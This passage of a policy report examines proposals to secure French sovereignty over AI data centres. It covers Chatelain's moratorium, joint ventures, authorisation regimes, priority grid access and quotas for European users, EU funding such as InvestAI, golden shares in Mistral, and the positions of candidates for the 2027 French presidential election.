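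The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states must both agree before it becomes law. The Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated a week later, reports that several European organisations support the proposal while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The US government had objected before the Commission published it. Latombe, the French inquiry's chairman, told ministers in May that an American representative had warned that presenting the package would be grounds for higher tariffs.

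## What do critics and politicians propose instead?

Cyrielle Chatelain, the Green deputy who wrote the National Assembly inquiry's report, wants a moratorium on data centres that don't serve sovereignty. This is the most drastic proposal and would stop most of the projects. Others would let foreigners build on certain conditions or rely more on European money. Rules about who can use the computers would probably do more for sovereignty than a ban based mainly on who develops the site, and they would cost less.

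### The moratorium

In the Assemblée nationale report, Chatelain calls for a moratorium on data-centre projects that do not meet the requirement of sovereignty ("projets de data centers ne répondant pas à l'impératif de souveraineté"). She defines these as projects developed by non-European companies, by investment funds or by property companies, and any project whose planned users are not European. Press reports that call the target "foreign" or "American" are therefore wrong, because the moratorium would also stop a French warehouse builder's projects but would allow those of a Swedish data-centre company with European customers.

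The choice of words makes a big difference to how much would stop. These are the shares of the 14.9 GW of grid power that developers had reserved by the spring, based on the inquiry's own figures:

| Developers covered | Power reserved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American companies only | 4.2 GW | 28% |
| All companies from outside the EU | 7.9 GW | 53% |
| Chatelain's definition, by type of developer | 11.6 GW | 78% |

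About 3.8 GW of the 11.6 GW belongs to property companies and investors from France and other EU countries. The 78% excludes French energy companies, which Chatelain doesn't name, although the moratorium might cover some of their sites because of their customers. She may have meant to include these companies, since she writes that property companies and investment funds account for more than 60% of the planned capacity, and the share is only 48% without energy companies. If the moratorium covered them as well, it would stop 91% of the reserved power and exempt only the European data-centre specialists.

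Chatelain gives no end date and does not explain what would happen to projects that already have permits, such as Fouju. She asks the state to examine every way to impose a moratorium quickly, which suggests that she had no legal route ready. EU law would be an obstacle. In a 2023 case about a Hungarian gravel quarry, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary could not block a takeover by an EU company with a foreign ultimate owner unless it showed a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. SoftBank could make a similar argument through a French subsidiary. The government might be able to show such a threat for a site that stores defence files, but it would struggle to do so for every warehouse builder.

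### Did the inquiry adopt it?

The moratorium is Chatelain's own proposal, although the inquiry adopted the report that contains it. She divided her ideas into 18 "recommendations", which she described as fairly consensual and quick to apply, and 29 "propositions" for deeper changes, including the moratorium (proposition 21).

The committee approved the whole report behind closed doors on 8 July 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026), only six members attended, and nobody except Chatelain mentioned the moratorium. Nicolas Bonnet, a fellow Green, said he broadly agreed with her conclusions. Vincent Thiébaut, from the centre-right party Horizons, and Virginie Duby-Muller, a conservative, talked about open-source software, payment systems and public aid to start-ups. The approval hardly amounts to a call for a moratorium by the French parliament, or even by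 these six deputies.

At that meeting, Chatelain summarised her proposal as covering projects that benefit non-European companies, which is narrower than what she had written. Philippe Latombe, the centrist chairman and the proposal's main critic on the committee, then described it more broadly, in a contribution annexed to the report, as a moratorium on new data centres in France. He called it "a bad idea".

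Latombe objects that a large data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, which France can't raise without foreign capital. Chatelain had anticipated complaints about the signal to investors and the blow to AI development, but replied that nobody had examined whether the projects would benefit the public, and that going ahead anyway was "irresponsible haste".

### What a moratorium would cost

A moratorium on Chatelain's terms would stop nearly all the data-centre investment announced at Choose France in June. Nebius, a Dutch company, is the only lead investor among the six pledges that clearly meets those terms. Ardian is French but is an investment firm, and the other lead investors come from outside the EU. Nebius accounts for about a tenth of the €79.5 billion, and its Béthune site could also fail to meet the terms if it is one of those serving Meta.

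The loss would be much smaller than the other €71 billion, because some of those data centres will probably never open. France would mostly lose construction work, equipment orders, electricity sales and some local tax revenue.

A moratorium that applied to existing projects would also harm sovereignty. It would stop Fouju, and with it Mistral's 200 MW, and would prevent SoftBank from building a hall at Bosquel for a French cloud company. Chatelain makes a reasonable case for a pause while the government decides what it wants from data centres, but a much weaker one for stopping a project because of its owner, even when all its users would be European.

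One of her reasons for a moratorium could be addressed without one. She considers the tax revenue from data centres uncertain because cloud companies don't pay France's digital services tax, which brings in €542 million from online platforms. Parliament could extend the tax to cloud services, although the US government already objects to it.

GreenVoice's petition *DATA CENTERS PARTOUT, DÉMOCRATIE NULLE PART*, which carries the logo of Data for Good, goes further and demands a public debate and a moratorium on all new "mega" data centres. The moratorium would apply to a giant Mistral campus as well as SoftBank's. It makes more sense than Chatelain's version for someone who mainly objects to the use of land, water and electricity, but it would not give French companies more computing power.

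### Public or French control

Latombe would prefer joint ventures with foreign investors in which the French side holds the majority, like China's in the 1990s. At Bosquel, SoftBank's French partner has a minority share.

This might cost less than it sounds. If the owners' share of SoftBank's first phase were €9 billion, as in the earlier example, 51% of it would cost about €4.6 billion. Bpifrance pledged more than twice that at the AI Action Summit. But French investors would also take on 51% of the owners' losses if the halls stayed empty, so the plan would no longer rest on other people's money. They would also have to accept European tenants who might pay less, since a French landlord looking for the highest rent would choose the same hyperscalers as SoftBank. Foreign investors might also refuse to give up control. They gave it up in China partly to reach a vast market, whereas France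 mainly offers electricity, which they can find elsewhere.

Chatelain's longer-term plan is public control of AI data centres. She suggests three ways to do it:

- Developers would need an authorisation, which they would get only if a site was immune from non-European law, met environmental standards and was open to different AI models and kinds of users.
- The state would grant concessions, as it does for motorways, and collect a fee on the computing or make sure that users got a good price.
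- A company with mostly public capital would invest in data centres, borrowing more cheaply than private developers can.

The authorisation would cost the state the least and is better targeted than the moratorium, because it would depend on how a data centre operates. But the immunity condition is strict enough that it would probably exclude any campus run by an American hyperscaler, and it might exclude SoftBank if the company ran the computers itself.

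The public investment company is the most expensive option. Cheaper borrowing would help somewhat, saving around €240 million a year if the state could borrow €36 billion over 15 years at 5% instead of 6%. But the €36 billion would probably count as public debt, which the state can hardly afford. A minister would also have to justify making taxpayers bear the risk of an AI slump when SoftBank had offered to bear it.

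The government prefers to persuade investors. One minister told deputies that Choose France attracts foreigners who want to help France become autonomous in data centres, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of parliamentary questions. The minister also said that a data centre has several layers and that France should be autonomous in as many as possible. This aim is sensible, but foreign developers mostly add to the layers France already controls, which are land and electricity.

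### Conditions short of a ban

Latombe tried unsuccessfully to reserve the status of "project of major national interest" for European companies. Foreign companies could still have built data centres under his proposal, but they would have needed the mayor's permit and might have had to wait for changes to local planning rules. The main drawback would have been delay, which would probably have affected the largest campuses most because they are the most likely to need the state's help.

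The status would work better as a bargaining tool if the government offered it to any company that promised some capacity to European users. SoftBank would then have a reason to make such a promise. Under Latombe's version, it could have qualified only by selling the project.

Another idea is to give European operators priority for grid connections. This would cost the state almost nothing and would help companies that have customers but no power. European data-centre specialists have reserved only 1.4 GW, so connecting them all first need not delay the others much, except where the local grid is full. However, UFE opposes ranking customers, and EU electricity law requires grid operators to treat users without discrimination, so a preference based on nationality would be hard to defend in court. A European company with priority could also sell its site to a hyperscaler, as property companies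 already hope to do, unless the connection contract prevented it.

Reserving part of each campus for European users deals more directly with the risk that hyperscalers will take all the space. A 20% share of SoftBank's first phase would be 620 MW, three times what Mistral has agreed to take at Fouju. It would be hard to find companies that can promise to pay for it, since a start-up can't sign a 15-year lease. If the state guaranteed the rent on the reserved 20%, it could owe around €1 billion a year in the worst case, based on the earlier estimate that the whole first phase needs €4.8 billion a year.

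A right of first refusal would be cheaper. European companies could have, say, six months to rent a fifth of each new hall at the market price, after which SoftBank could let any unrented space to anyone. Hyperscalers that want whole buildings would dislike this, and many European companies would still find the market price too high. But the developer would lose little, and the government would find out how much European demand there is.

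The government could try this without a new law at Bouchain, where SoftBank was still only the preferred bidder in June. EDF, which owns the land, could write the condition into the construction lease. It might have to accept a lower rent in return, but the reduction would show how much the sovereignty condition costs.

### European buyers and European money

Chatelain also wants to bring European suppliers more customers. She supports a "Buy European Act" and wants the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to require that sensitive public data be protected from foreign law as strongly as it is under SecNumCloud. She would add European ownership to the government's criteria for a European digital service.

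This would help European cloud companies even if SoftBank owned the buildings they rented. But the French state is too small a customer to fill the new campuses. Chatelain told the committee that public bodies spend about €1.5 billion a year with non-European suppliers and could move about €1 billion of that to existing alternatives. Most of that €1 billion is spent on software, but even if all of it went on renting data centres, it would cover only about a fifth of the rent on SoftBank's first phase.

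European investment is also small compared with the foreign pledges. Mistral announced in February 2026 that it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden, less than 3% of the price of SoftBank's first phase. Mistral is also building in France, but its Swedish investment suggests that even France's leading AI company does not think all its computers need to be in France.

The EU has more money but has to spread it over 27 countries. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large sites for training AI models. The €200 billion figure calls for caution because most of the money is supposed to come from private investors.

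The €20 billion is also less than half of SoftBank's €45 billion, which doesn't include chips. At Jensen Huang's prices, €20 billion would pay for 0.4 to 0.5 GW of fully equipped capacity. Equipping SoftBank's 3.1 GW to the same standard would cost €133 billion to €158 billion. The EU's money could therefore give European researchers and companies a useful amount of computing power, but it couldn't replace the campuses planned for northern France.

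Eight European groups announced an alliance in Paris in December 2026, the same week Macron called for faster investment in AI. The alliance should face the same questions SoftBank's plan faced in June about its sites, its deadlines and how much of the money has been committed.

A cheaper way to use public money would be to prevent foreign takeovers of European AI companies. Chatelain proposes that the state hold a "golden share", a stake with special veto rights, in Mistral and in ChapsVision, the company replacing Palantir. The state could then object to a sale of strategic assets or to an investor buying too much of either company. Without that protection, if an American group bought Mistral, the 200 MW at Fouju could end up serving that group even though nothing at the site had changed.

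Parliament would first have to amend the rules, which cover only companies that were already eligible at the start of 2018. Bpifrance would also have to raise its stake in Mistral from 2% to 5%. At Mistral's valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025, the extra 3% would have cost about €350 million. Investors might pay less for shares they can't freely sell. Chatelain replies that the state's confidence would help Mistral win customers, which is plausible for a defence ministry but less so for a German retailer.

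### Does talk of sovereignty drive investors away?

Some critics think the government already talks too much about sovereignty. When Google put €13 billion into Finland in September 2026, the French free-market magazine Contrepoints argued that such talk drives investors away. Like France, the Nordic countries can offer investors low-carbon electricity, and their data centres need less power for cooling.

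These companies can indeed go elsewhere, as Fluidstack did when it left Bosquel. A condition that lowers the rent by a few per cent could matter when lenders are already hesitating. Such a condition could also hurt French companies that use AI, because they benefit when suppliers of any nationality compete to build capacity.

But Google's choice is weak evidence that French speeches were to blame. The company has run a large data centre at Hamina in Finland since 2011, and companies often expand where they already have land, staff and power. SoftBank made its pledge despite Macron's years of warnings about dependence on the United States. Investors seem willing to put up with such talk as long as it doesn't cost them money.

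Binding rules would test the free-market argument better, but France has hardly tried any. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report from the business school EGE, argues that France needs more data centres to be sovereign. It describes the €109 billion from the AI Action Summit as "mobilised", although that total includes the €10 billion from Fluidstack.

Roland Lescure seems to want both foreign money and full independence. According to the Assemblée nationale, he told deputies that investment in AI companies, data centres and electricity would provide "sovereign solutions" with a supply chain entirely in France and Europe. No proposal discussed here would achieve that, because all would still rely on Nvidia's chips.

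### The candidates for 2027

François Ruffin, a left-wing deputy from the Somme, where SoftBank plans to build at Bosquel, has the clearest position of the candidates. On 9 October 2026 he called for a moratorium on building data centres. The headline on the trade site Batiactu, *François Ruffin propose un moratoire sur les datas centers non souverains* (2026), limits the moratorium to "non-sovereign" ones.

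In his campaign's *Plan DATA CENTERS* (Nous Président !, 2026), Ruffin accepts that France needs its own computing capacity for researchers, public services and companies. He complains that the state gives foreign investors faster grid connections, special planning status and lower electricity tax "without asking anything in return". This is largely true, but like the government, he treats the pledges as more solid than they are. He writes that France "attracted" $69 billion of foreign investment in data centres in 2025, whereas the EGE report, citing the UN's trade and development body, describes the same sum as announcements.

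The other candidates have mostly been vaguer. Gabriel Attal, Raphaël Glucksmann, Marine Le Pen, Édouard Philippe and Bruno Retailleau debated AI in Paris on 4 December (AgoraVox, *Comment réglementer l'IA ?*, 2026). All five wanted "sovereign" AI but disagreed about taxing the technology and about European digital rules (Loupia, *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, 2026). Euronews reported that they also clashed over how to achieve technological sovereignty. Voters can infer very little about what would happen to SoftBank's plan from a word that candidates from the centre-left to the far right all use.

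RTL's *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) featured public-sector jobs in its headline. Philippe wanted to reorganise the civil service, while Glucksmann warned against cutting posts. Neither position has much to do with the data centres.

Some of the sharpest critics of American technology were also absent from the debate. Ruffin did not take part, nor did Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who wants "digital decolonisation", or Marine Tondelier, who leads Chatelain's party. Mélenchon and Tondelier had both joined the other five in an employers' debate in August, according to Il Foglio's *France and ‘courage’* (2026).

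Party representatives had gone into more detail at a debate in Marseille in September. Pablo Pillaud-Vivien of the left-wing magazine Regards reports in *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer* that the Socialist leader Olivier Faure stressed the environmental impact of data centres. Manuel Bompard, from Mélenchon's party, wanted public investment and economic planning. Alexandre Loubet, from Le Pen's party, suggested specialising in fields where France is already strong, such as robotics. That could mean spending less on giant data centres, but Loubet may have meant that France should specialise and build them too.

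Both Bompard and the conservative Xavier Bertrand invoked sovereignty when discussing data centres. Bertrand heads the Hauts-de-France region, where SoftBank has chosen all its named sites, so he has a strong local reason to want the investment. Pillaud-Vivien observed that politicians use the word while wanting opposite things, since some want to welcome the American giants and others want to break free of them.

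The next president will still have time to impose conditions on some of the projects. SoftBank probably has until March 2028, about ten months after the new president takes office, to get a building permit for its 1.3 GW project. A government that wants space for European companies could ask for it while SoftBank still needs the permit. At Fouju, which already has its permits, the government would have to rely mainly on Bpifrance's influence as a shareholder.
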